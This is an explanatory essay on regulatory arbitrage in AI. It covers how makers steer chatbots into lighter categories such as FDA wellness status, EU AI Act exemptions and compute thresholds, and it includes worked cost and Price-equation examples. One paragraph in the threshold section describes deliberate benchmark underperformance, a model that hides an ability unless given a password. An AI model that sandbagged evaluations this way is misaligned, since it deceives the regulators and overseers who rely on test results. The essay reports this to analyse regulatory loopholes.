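# Regulatory arbitrage and which AI systems reach users

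## What regulatory arbitrage is and how it can select among AI systems

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging a product or business so that it falls under lighter rules, without much changing what it does for the user. Legal scholars took the word "arbitrage" from finance, where it means profiting from a difference between two prices for the same thing. In regulatory arbitrage, the gain comes from a difference between two sets of legal duties. Tax planners, lenders and ride-hailing companies have all practiced it. Companies that sell AI have similar opportunities, because the law often classifies an AI product by what its maker says it is for.

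Suppose a company has a chatbot that talks with anxious people, teaches them breathing exercises and asks each evening how their day went. In the United States, if the company claims that the chatbot helps treat an anxiety disorder, the chatbot is a medical device, and the company must register it, take it through review before sale, run a quality system and report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the company claims only that the chatbot helps people manage stress, it may be able to sell the same software as a general wellness product, a low-risk health product that the FDA chooses not to regulate as a medical device under the policy in *General Wellness* (2026). Which rules apply depends largely on the intended use, meaning the purpose a maker states or implies.

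For the maker, the second description removes a good deal of cost and delay. The conversations are the same, so the user may notice no difference. But no regulator has looked at the evidence, and the FDA warns that wellness status does not show a product to be safe or effective. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026, a briefing from the US Congress's audit office. The FDA had by then authorized no chatbot for mental health care, so none of the chatbots they used had come through the device route. That route is also unsettled, as the FDA (2026) was still asking in August 2026 for comments on how to evaluate medical devices with generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards.

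The wellness class is one of many examples of a lighter category, which is a legal class, exemption or jurisdiction with fewer binding duties than another the same product could fall under. A shadow bank, a lender that takes no deposits, avoids much of banking regulation while making loans that look like any bank's to the borrower. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, separately from systems for a listed high-risk use such as screening job applicants. A companion chatbot, an AI product for ongoing personal or emotional conversation, can do much of what a counseling app does without its maker claiming any health purpose.

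### Arbitrage and its neighbors

Most definitions of regulatory arbitrage rest on a gap between substance and form. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, describes this as the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, collects several such definitions and distinguishes two ways to exploit the gap. A company can move between jurisdictions, as Facebook did when it shifted the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office to its US headquarters ahead of stricter European privacy law. Or it can stay where it is and, like the chatbot maker, move between legal categories so that a different law applies to the same activity.

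The definition fits finance better than it fits AI. Two financial contracts with identical cash flows are the same in substance, but two versions of a chatbot may hold the same conversations in ordinary use and respond completely differently when a user mentions suicide. If a maker drops crisis referrals when moving to the lighter category, the product is still "much the same" for most users most of the time, which is why the definition needs the word "much".

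Evasion breaks the law. A company evades device regulation if it advertises a cure for anxiety disorders but calls the product "wellness" in the small print. Avoision, a term from the legal scholar Leo Katz, falls between evasion and lawful avoidance. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) count conduct as avoision if it complies with the text of a law, runs contrary to the law's intent, and brings the company some benefit, such as lower compliance costs. One of their examples is a 2001 Chrysler car designed to count as a "light truck" under easier environmental rules. Light trucks were subject to an import tax, so Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats.

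Some arbitrage defeats no purpose. Congress deliberately excluded software for a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, so a meditation timer whose maker avoids medical claims is outside that definition, as Congress intended. A "stress" app is a better candidate for avoision if its maker knows that most users have a diagnosed disorder and designs it for them. Partnoy wants intent to count, though it is hard to prove in practice. In the abstract of the same article, in volume 107 of the *Georgetown Law Journal*, Partnoy urges scholars to stop calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal" and to ask whether the people doing it reasonably believe they deserve the favorable treatment.

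Regulatory entrepreneurship differs from all of these in its aim. Barry and Pollman (2016), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, coined the term for a business whose plan depends on changing the law, often by growing before regulators act. An arbitrageur profits from a gap in the law and needs it to stay open, while a regulatory entrepreneur needs either a change in the law or a credible promise from regulators not to enforce it. One company can do both. In Pollman's account, Uber arbitraged employment law by classifying drivers as contractors, for which it had at least a plausible argument, but it set out to change taxi law, which was prohibitive nearly everywhere. An AI company would be a regulatory entrepreneur if it offered diagnoses where only physicians may give them and counted on legislators to change the law.

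### Three channels of selection

The choice of category matters widely if it changes which products people use and what safeguards those products have. A safeguard here is anything that lowers the risk of harm to users or others, such as testing, refusals, crisis referral, human review or monitoring. A selection pressure is a force that makes some kinds of product enter the market, survive or grow more than others. Differences in legal duties can create this pressure by affecting which products enter or leave the market, how companies redesign them, and how much they grow.

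Whether companies enter or leave a market depends on fixed costs, which they must pay before a product earns anything. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. A large laboratory could easily afford this, but a startup might launch in a less regulated category or not launch at all. A company already selling a regulated device may also withdraw it after losing customers to free wellness apps.

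Redesign is less obvious because the product stays on the market. A maker can cut safeguards that the lighter category does not require, or remove a protective function that would push the product into the heavier category. Under the FDA's policy, a product that names a specific disease or urges a specific clinical action is no longer a wellness product, so the maker of the stress chatbot has a reason to keep its warnings vague. Legal risk shaped file-sharing software in a similar way. Gnutella's designers did without central control, hoping to avoid the kind of legal trouble that shut Napster down. Pollman notes that the resulting software had problems with stability and performance.

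A product in a more lightly regulated category can also grow faster, because it can be cheaper, reach the market sooner and require less of its users. Pollman reports that avoiding sales tax gave Amazon a price advantage of 8 to 10% over local shops for its first fifteen years. But lighter regulation does not always win customers. The file-sharing services eventually lost out to licensed ones such as Apple's iTunes, and a health product may gain users because a regulator has approved it.

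### How the average can fall when no product gets worse

The average user's safeguards can weaken even if no product changes, because products with weaker safeguards can grow faster. In an invented example, product A, a device, has a safeguard score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and product B, a wellness app, scores 0.5. Each has 1 million users, so the average user has a score of 0.70. A year later, A has 1.2 million users and B has 3 million. Neither product's safeguards have changed, but the average has fallen to (1.2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5) / 4.2, or 0.61. If B's maker also loosens its safeguards to 0.4 during the year, the average falls to 0.54.

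An inspector who audited each product separately would find nothing wrong in the first case and a modest decline at B in the second. The inspector would miss most of the fall because it comes from people moving or arriving.

To separate the parts, write q for a product's share of users at the start and q′ for its share at the end, and z and z′ for its safeguard score at those two dates. Z is the average over all users. The change in Z is the sum of q′z′ over all products minus the sum of qz. Adding and subtracting the sum of q′z splits this change in two:

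ΔZ = Σ (q′ − q) z + Σ q′ (z′ − z)

The first sum measures the effect of growth. It multiplies each product's original score by the change in its share of users. B's share rises from 50% to about 71% and A's falls by the same amount, which gives −0.086. The second sum measures the effect of redesign. B's score falls by 0.1, which gives −0.071 when weighted by B's final share. Together the two sums account for the drop of 0.157, from 0.70 to 0.543.

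This is the Price equation, which George Price worked out around 1970 for population genetics and meant for selection of any kind. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in these steps and then puts it in its usual statistical form. Let w be a product's growth factor, its users at the end divided by its users at the start, and let W be the average of w over the starting users. Then:

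ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w Δz) / W

Cov is the covariance, which measures whether products with higher scores tend to grow faster or slower than the rest, and E is an average. Both are weighted by starting share. The average safeguard changes because products with stronger and weaker safeguards grow at different rates, and because products themselves change, with changes at fast-growing products counting for more. In the example, w is 1.2 for A and 3 for B, W is 2.1, the covariance is −0.18 and the redesign average is −0.15. Dividing the last two by W gives the same two parts as before. If all products had equal safeguards, or all grew at the same rate, the covariance would be zero and only redesign could change the average.

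*Population Thinking, Price's Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* (2004) applies the formula to firms and industries, and calls its second part an innovation effect. Economists who have divided productivity growth this way have mostly found that learning inside firms accounts for most of it, and shifts of business between firms for rather little. Safeguards need not follow the same pattern as productivity, but this is a reason not to assume that shifts of business between firms are the stronger channel.

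The split between growth and redesign depends on the method chosen. Frank gives an alternative version that measures redesign using the starting shares and growth using the final scores. With the same invented numbers, this version assigns −0.107 to growth and −0.05 to redesign, so growth accounts for 68% of the same total fall instead of 55%. The two versions differ in how they divide the damage B does by loosening its safeguards while also growing, and the data can't determine which division is correct.

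A product that leaves the market has a growth factor of zero, so the growth part already covers exits. New products need an extra term, which Frank supplies. If newcomers hold a share p of the final users, the total change is (1 − p) times the change among the old products, plus p times the difference between the newcomers' average score and the old average. Suppose product C enters with a score of 0.6 and gains 0.8 million users, or 16% of the final total. Its term is 0.16 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.016, even though C raises the final average from 0.54 to 0.55. The term is negative because the formula compares C with last year's market, but a regulator deciding whether to let C in would want to compare it with this year's.

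Results also depend on whether deployment (how much a system is used) is measured in users, hours, conversations or decisions. If B's users talked with it three times as long as A's users did, the average weighted by hours would start at 0.60 and fall to 0.55 without any redesign.

None of this explains why B grew. Critics have called the Price equation a tautology. Frank accepts that it is an identity but defends it as a way of separating the things one wants to study. Causes have to come from outside the equation. For instance, suppose growth depends on two traits, safeguards z and price y. The covariance between growth and safeguards is then the effect of safeguards on growth times the variance of z, plus the effect of price on growth times the covariance of y and z. B may have grown only because it was free, with users indifferent to its safeguards. The average level of safeguards would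 still fall, because the free product was also the laxer one. With only two products, nobody could tell whether price or safeguards caused the growth. Uber's growth is hard to explain for the same reason. Its contractor model kept fares low, but Pollman points out that riders also liked the app and being able to get a car in the suburbs.

Blaming arbitrage for the falling average requires knowing how the market would have looked with the lighter category closed. B might have stayed small, or its maker might have paid for better safeguards and B might have grown anyway. A falling average also doesn't mean that anyone is worse off. The score would be 0.61 whether B's 2 million additional users had left a safer product or had no help before.

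### Three views

One view is that arbitrage spreads AI with weaker safeguards, because makers who choose legal categories with lighter rules save money and grow faster. Yew and colleagues warn that conduct can follow the letter of the law and still do harm. A second view is that lighter rules let useful products reach people who would otherwise go without. This view draws support from Barry and Pollman's observation that companies which challenge the law can help remove rules whose costs exceed their benefits. A third view is that the legal category matters less than it seems, because liability, reputation and the strictest markets determine the safeguards. Pollman describes how public anger, and then London's refusal to renew Uber's license in 2017, forced the company to accept more oversight.

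These views are consistent with the same numbers in the example but explain them differently. Do the rules move products into more lightly regulated categories, or would technology and demand have moved them there anyway? What happened to telehealth's safeguards when governments relaxed its rules? Do AI products in lighter categories behave worse than their more heavily regulated rivals, and if so, do the rules catch up once a product has many users? The first view also suggests that governance, meaning the binding duties on a product and how far anyone enforces them, will be weakest where deployment is largest.

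## How an AI product is placed in a lighter legal category

A company that wants to reduce its legal duties for an AI product can keep the product outside a law's scope, fit it into an exemption, or accept that the law applies and aim for a class with fewer duties. These are the three tiers in the taxonomy of avoision that Yew and colleagues built with the EU AI Act in mind.

They wrote in 2025, when companies were still working out how to respond to the Act, and found little documented avoision of it. Most of their strategies are hypotheses supported by precedents from other fields. For example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to make seeds that had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified. A precedent like this makes a strategy plausible, but it does not show how many AI companies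 use it.

### Changing the stated purpose

The maker of the stress chatbot in the previous section only had to change its claims. Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A 2016 exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software applies only if the software is unrelated to any disease. The FDA also does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, even those that may legally be devices. So one wellness app can be outside device law while another is a device that the FDA has chosen not to examine. The second app is in a weaker position because the FDA can change its policy without Congress.

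To qualify for the lighter category, a product must have only wellness uses and pose a low risk. Its maker may make claims about stress or relaxation. The maker may also mention a chronic disease if the medical literature or professional bodies accept that lifestyle affects it, but only by saying that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. The maker of an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise can therefore claim that these habits may help people live well with anxiety.

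To assess risk, the FDA asks whether the product pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology that could hurt people without specific controls. Its examples of products that fail are all physical, such as sunlamps, lasers and electrical brain stimulators, and none involves harm from a conversation, which is the main way a chatbot could hurt someone. But the FDA also advises makers to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type, which could keep a chatbot that closely resembles a regulated therapy program out of the lighter category.

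The January 2026 guidance replaced a 2019 version and mainly widened the policy for wearables. Noninvasive sensors may now estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose for wellness purposes, as long as the maker has validated any value that looks like a clinical one. The formal definition of a wellness product did not change, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026), so the new version probably makes little difference to a chatbot without sensors. If a watch estimates a very high blood pressure, it may suggest seeing a health professional, but it may not name hypertension or call the reading abnormal.

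Changing the claims made for a product doesn't change the software, and it changes the risks only if it changes who uses the product. A wellness label might deter people who need treatment, or it might attract people who would otherwise have seen a doctor. The FDA can also consider more than the label, since its policy covers advertising, the user interface and the product's functions. An app labeled "wellness" that gives treatment guidance would fail the FDA's test for wellness products.

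### Adding a human reviewer

Clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians choose tests and treatments, is separately excluded from the device definition if it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. It must not process medical images or signals, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the other three: the software must display or analyze medical information, support recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. Device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), so the exclusion does not help makers of consumer chatbots.

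The maker of a diagnostic tool could therefore avoid device law by selling it to clinics instead of patients, removing its image analysis and displaying reasons next to each recommendation. The patient's risk then depends on what the clinician does. The criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible, so the software does not become a device when a tired doctor accepts every suggestion. Yew and colleagues cite a review which found that people tend to over-rely on AI advice and often pass on its errors. They also cite the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who discussed in 2023 how makers could use a human in the loop to arbitrage the 2016 exclusion.

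Displaying the reasons for a recommendation is the hard part for a large language model. Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the FDA is more likely to call a product a device the more it is a "black box" to clinicians. A language model can easily produce a list of reasons, but they may have little to do with how it arrived at the recommendation, so a doctor could check every one and still miss an error.

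FDA policy has led makers to change these products. Its 2022 guidance required decision support software to offer several recommendations, and critics complained that developers had to build in artificial choices, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Since January 2026, the FDA has chosen not to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) nevertheless finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation, because many older policies remain. The FDA issued this guidance and the wellness guidance without public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). They add that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA commissioner presented both as promoting AI innovation.

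Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might add a "human veneer" to an AI system and then argue that it no longer counts as one under the EU AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as machine-based and as having some autonomy, and a tool that only gives advice people can ignore arguably has none. This argument looks weak because the definition, as given in the amended text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so its drafters expected people to check some regulated systems.

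A company could also wrap the model in ordinary software. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, exclude software that only follows rules written by people. The company could have an AI model generate a large set of answers in advance and let users find them through simple keyword search, but users would still get any mistakes the model had made.

A human reviewer is more useful under Article 6(3) of the Act. A system for a listed high-risk use can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgment itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, simplified the registration but still lets national authorities request the provider's assessment. Systems that profile individuals cannot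 use this exception, so most software that ranks job applicants should not qualify.

American lawmakers face similar proposals. Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed rules that would cover AI only if it is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Yew and colleagues point out that this could let Workday argue that the rules do not cover a tool that merely collates signals for an employer. Driver-assistance levels similarly depend on whether a human is supposed to supervise the car.

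### Keeping the system away from the EU

The AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and to organizations in the EU that use AI systems. It also applies to foreign companies if the system's output is used in the EU. Suppose a lender runs its credit model in New York, shows the result to an employee there and sends only the employee's decision to an applicant in Paris. By Yew and colleagues' reasoning, the lender could argue that the AI output was not used in the EU because only a person's decision was sent there. The applicant would be no safer unless the employee really reconsidered the case.

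To prevent circumvention, Recital 22 extends the Act to foreign companies to the extent that they intend the output for use in the EU. But a recital is not itself binding, and the lender could still dispute whose output the decision was.

Courts may also be skeptical of arguments about where a computer is. In a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law, Google argued that its conduct took place in the cloud and on remote servers. The district court refused to dismiss the case, because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address. Training a model abroad may be a more effective way to avoid EU law. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but whether that law covers training outside the EU is unsettled. Moving training abroad mainly puts authors and artists at risk,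 rather than users.

### Using the research and open-source exemptions

The Act does not apply to AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Yew and colleagues think that companies could label commercial work as research, keep the results secret and still gain patents and talented staff. They cite as a precedent Japan's whaling program, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. They also mention US patent cases in which defendants tried to use a research exemption for profitable work and lost.

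The development exemption has little effect on users while a system stays in the laboratory. It does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and it ends once the product is on the market. A company that builds a system for its own use in the EU also counts as putting it into service, so it cannot avoid the Act just by keeping the product in-house. The more realistic danger is that a dataset or model from exempt research ends up in a commercial product and nobody checks how it was made.

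Researchers have also complained that the exemption covers too little. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's duties apply to many more cases than AI researchers realize. According to the summary *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a 2026 paper by Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis argues that unclear rules on real-world testing and on what counts as a "sole purpose" create potential loopholes, while a strict reading could impede legitimate research.

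The EU AI Act's open-source exemption covers products that people use. AI systems under free and open-source licenses are outside the Act unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules, which cover chatbots among other things. General-purpose models get a narrower exemption. The license must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the maker must publish its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information on its architecture and use (Orrick, *The EU AI Act*, 2024). The maker must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models, do not qualify.

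Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it and users run it privately, but it also lets anyone strip out its safeguards, and the maker can neither monitor its use nor recall it. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might release a model without its safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen for harmful content. They also describe "open-washing", in which a company calls a model open but withholds documentation or restricts its use. *Open Source and AI*, by the consultancy inno³, gives Meta's LLaMA models as an example because of the restrictions in their license. A model with such a license should fail the test for the exemption, so open-washing would work only if regulators accepted the company's claim that the model is open.

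### Presenting a specialized tool as a general one

The Act's high-risk class covers AI for certain listed uses, including some in education, such as grading and admissions. A system is classified by its intended purpose, which the Act takes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Yew and colleagues describe a company that releases a general-purpose model and mentions education as one of many uses. That company could reach the same schools as the maker of an education product but have fewer legal duties. They suggest this may already be happening and cite material on education from Google and Anthropic. But both companies had general-purpose models to sell anyway, so their interest in schools is not evidence that the Act influenced them.

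Under the law, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by building its product on a general-purpose model. The rules for general-purpose AI apply to models, whereas the chatbot that a student opens is a system built on a model. That system is high-risk if its provider intends it for grading, but it stays out of the category if the provider's documents and advertising don't include that purpose. A teacher can paste thirty essays into a general chatbot, ask for marks and get much the same service as from a dedicated grading tool, whose maker will have to manage the risks of that use.

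Health products have a similar gap. A general chatbot can answer a question about chest pain without its maker claiming a medical purpose, though the FDA could treat advertising that promotes diagnosis as evidence of one. If the chatbot is not a device, device law does not require its maker to find out whether its answers are better or worse than those of a specialized product.

The EU's July 2026 amendments let a provider's stated purpose affect whether its AI is classed as high-risk, but they also limit that effect. The high-risk class includes AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device. Under the amendments, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the provider determines that purpose. A component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger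 people, whatever the provider intended. The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft when the amendments came out, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The same amendments created a ban that relabeling alone cannot avoid. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited the sale of AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems meant for this purpose. It also covers any system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material without significant technical modification, unless the provider has put reasonable safeguards in place. The maker of a general image generator therefore has to add filters or other protections even if it disclaims this purpose.

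### Handing the duties to someone else

The Act gives most duties to the provider, the company that develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. A deployer, which uses a system in its work, has fewer duties. A deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider then no longer has the provider's duties for that particular system.

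This gives the original provider a reason to describe its product's uses narrowly. Suppose a software company sells a general writing assistant, and its terms say that customers must not turn it into a high-risk system. A small recruitment agency then sets it up to rank job applicants. The agency has now taken on the provider's duties, which include testing and technical documentation for a model it did not build. The July 2026 amendments require the original provider to help by sharing documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, and they add fines for refusing. But the European Union kept an exception for providers that have clearly ruled out high-risk use, so the sentence in the software company's terms frees it from that duty too. The applicants are still formally protected by law, but the agency responsible for protecting them knows very little about the model.

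Deployers have the opposite incentive, to change as little as possible. A change counts as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Yew and colleagues expect some deployers to steer a model with written instructions instead of fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). The two methods can have the same effect on the model's behavior, but a deployer that only wrote instructions can more easily argue that it modified nothing. Yew and colleagues compare this with data protection law, where Microsoft has argued that schools, as the controllers of their students' data, were responsible for informing the students about its use.

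### Staying under a threshold

Some categories depend on a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and meet cybersecurity requirements. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

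A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The extra 6% of text is unlikely to make the model noticeably more dangerous.

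A provider can also stay below the Act's computation threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Yew and colleagues cite research in which small distilled models did nearly as well as other models on relevant benchmarks. The Act's recitals count the computation used to generate synthetic training data but do not mention the computation used to train the larger model. A provider could instead spread training across many devices, so that the total is hard to measure. All of these methods can reduce the measured computation much more than they reduce the risk.

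The Act also refers to capability benchmarks, and Yew and colleagues expect companies to choose tests on which their models do badly, or to make a model underperform on purpose. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model can be made to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Volkswagen set a precedent when it installed devices that reduced its cars' emissions during tests. But Volkswagen broke the law, so a company that copied it would probably be guilty of evasion rather than avoision.

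Revenue thresholds in US state AI laws work in a similar way, and so do the dates on which a law begins to apply. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the EU market before the high-risk rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes. If a major safety improvement counted as a significant change, companies might put it off and users could lose out, although few AI companies could leave a product unchanged for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

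### What a company saves

The compliance cost estimates in the previous section, up to €400,000 for some systems or up to 17% of development costs, are unevenly supported. Yew and colleagues take the 17% from a 2021 study by Laurer, Renda and Yeung for the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The study appeared the year the Commission first proposed the Act, three years before the final text. For the €400,000, Yew and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese of what AI practitioners think of the Act. They also cite the EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, which is a different law and looks like a citation error. Both figures are upper limits, and neither measures what companies have spent on complying with the Act in force.

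A company has to weigh these savings against the risk of a fine. Yew and colleagues cite Article 99(3), which sets penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, and argue that fines on this scale push companies to obey the letter of the Act while looking for ways around its purpose. But Article 99(3) covers prohibited practices. Article 99(4) sets a lower maximum of €15 million or 3% of revenue for violations of the high-risk duties, which matter more to a company choosing between categories.

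The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. The July 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to somewhat larger firms for most violations. A company with €10 million in revenue would therefore face a fine of at most €300,000 for breaking the high-risk rules, which is less than the highest estimate of the cost of compliance. Such a company might be tempted to ignore the rules rather than look for a way around them, although regulators can also order a product off the market.

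Most of these savings are still in the future. The original bans have applied since February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 and, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses, the transparency duties since August 2026. The high-risk duties were delayed and will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendments left the compute threshold and the research and open-source exemptions unchanged. A company that stays out of the high-risk class today is avoiding duties that do not yet bind its competitors either, which is one reason so little avoision of the Act has been documented.

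## The view that arbitrage spreads AI with weaker safeguards

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, so people who think arbitrage already spreads AI with weaker safeguards take many of their examples from American health chatbots. In *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) write that many developers "deliberately frame their products as wellness, lifestyle, or 'companionship' tools" to avoid medical device rules. In their research for the institute Data & Society, they found that language models regularly work as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them.

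Quincy Martin and Alex Peile bring a similar charge against ChatGPT Health in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026). OpenAI launched the product in January 2026 to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, using health records that they upload. OpenAI says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", which Martin and Peile think it plausibly wrote to keep the product outside the legal definition of a medical device. They also complain that its advertisements mention no safeguards against people using it for diagnosis, though advertisements are a poor guide to what safeguards a product has. Martin and Peile argue that the FDA could already treat ChatGPT Health as a device, because the agency may consider a product's design and how customers are known to use it. If they are right, ChatGPT Health avoids device regulation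 only because the FDA is not enforcing the law, and OpenAI's conduct is closer to unpunished evasion than to arbitrage.

The National Law Review reports, without assigning blame, that many AI manufacturers try to avoid FDA regulation by positioning their products as general wellness products or as decision support that is not a device. According to *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), such moves are rational wherever duties increase with assessed risk, because companies then have reason to "minimise formal exposure rather than substantive impact", and the harm reappears in another form. Yew and colleagues quote the legal scholar Julie Cohen: "Power interprets regulation as damage, and routes around it".

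The argument does not depend on companies' motives, and it can be set out like this:

1. Safeguards cost money and delay a product's launch.
2. Users cannot easily see which products have them, so they will not pay much more for those products.
3. Lighter categories omit the duty to have them.
4. Companies in lighter categories therefore have fewer of them.
5. Those companies also launch sooner and grow faster than companies in heavier categories.
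6. So a growing share of people use AI with weaker safeguards.

### What each route earns

Suppose the maker of the stress chatbot plans over 36 months and expects a margin of $0.4 million for every month the product is on sale, whichever category it is in. All the figures are invented. The device route costs $6 million and takes 18 months to launch, leaving 18 months of sales that bring in $7.2 million, for a net of $1.2 million. The wellness route costs $0.5 million and takes 3 months to launch, leaving 33 months of sales that bring in $13.2 million, for a net of $12.7 million. A 15% chance of a $4 million penalty from a regulator would reduce the expected net from the wellness route by $0.6 million, to $12.1 million.

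The expected penalty would have to be $11.5 million to make the routes equal. At a 15% chance of punishment, the penalty itself would have to be about $77 million, almost six times what the chatbot would bring in over the whole period. A startup would go bankrupt before paying that much, so even a fine this large might not deter it. Catching more companies would not be enough either, because a company certain to pay $4 million would still net $8.7 million.

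An order to take the chatbot off the market would be a stronger threat, but it would make the wellness route the worse choice for the company only if it ended sales within about four months of launch. Regulators seldom act that fast, and they may find a product harder to ban once it has many users.

The wellness product's 15 extra months of sales account for $6 million of the $11.5 million gap, and its lower costs account for the other $5.5 million. A regulator could narrow the gap by reviewing products faster, without dropping any requirement. The gap would also shrink if insurers or clinics paid more for a reviewed product. But to match the wellness route within 36 months, the device would need a margin of about $1 million a month, two and a half times that of the wellness product. With a margin of $0.6 million a month, it would take about six years to catch up.

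The device route can take much longer than 18 months. Kintsugi, a startup whose AI checked people's voices for signs of depression and anxiety, told an FDA advisory committee that it had worked with the agency for four years on a De Novo submission, the route for devices with no equivalent on the market. By its own count, it took seven years to get from first prototype to clinical use. Kintsugi shut down its commercial operations in 2026, after spending $30 million in total. It had asked for more resources to speed up the FDA's feedback, not for lower standards. Woebot Health also shut down its therapy chatbot, and its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The company's next product is meant to avoid the agency.

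Such closures support the claim that the heavier route is expensive, but they do not show that users moved to laxer products. Careful makers also sometimes leave for reasons unrelated to the law. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that Joe Braidwood closed the therapy platform Yara AI after deciding it was too dangerous. If cautious founders are the most likely to quit, the market's average safeguards can weaken even where every product faces the same rules.

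Companies can also take the two routes in turn. Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2022), in *Skating the line between general wellness products and regulated devices*, describe companies that launch a wellness product, use its customers to refine it and show there is a market, and then apply to sell it as a device. Happify did something similar when it gained users and data with a wellness app and then, after the FDA relaxed its rules for psychiatric apps during the pandemic, launched a prescription product for depression and anxiety while still selling wellness services. Simon and colleagues do not think the practice is necessarily harmful.

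In the invented example, a company that launched a wellness product after 3 months and moved it to the device category after 18 would spend $6.5 million and net $6.7 million, before any penalty. That is much more than it would net from the device route alone, but much less than from staying in the wellness category. The company would have a reason to switch only if device status added at least $0.33 million to its monthly margin for the remaining 18 months. So a product may later leave the lighter category, but its maker needs a buyer who values the review.

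The example explains why a company would choose the lighter category, but not why it would drop safeguards. Much of the $6 million might go to clinical trials and paperwork. If testing, crisis referral and monitoring cost $1 million of it, the wellness company could pay for them voluntarily and still expect to net $11.1 million. It would leave them out only if it expected them to be worth less than $1 million in sales, reputation and fewer lawsuits. The second premise, that users cannot see safeguards, therefore matters as much as the cost of compliance.

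### The game between companies and governments

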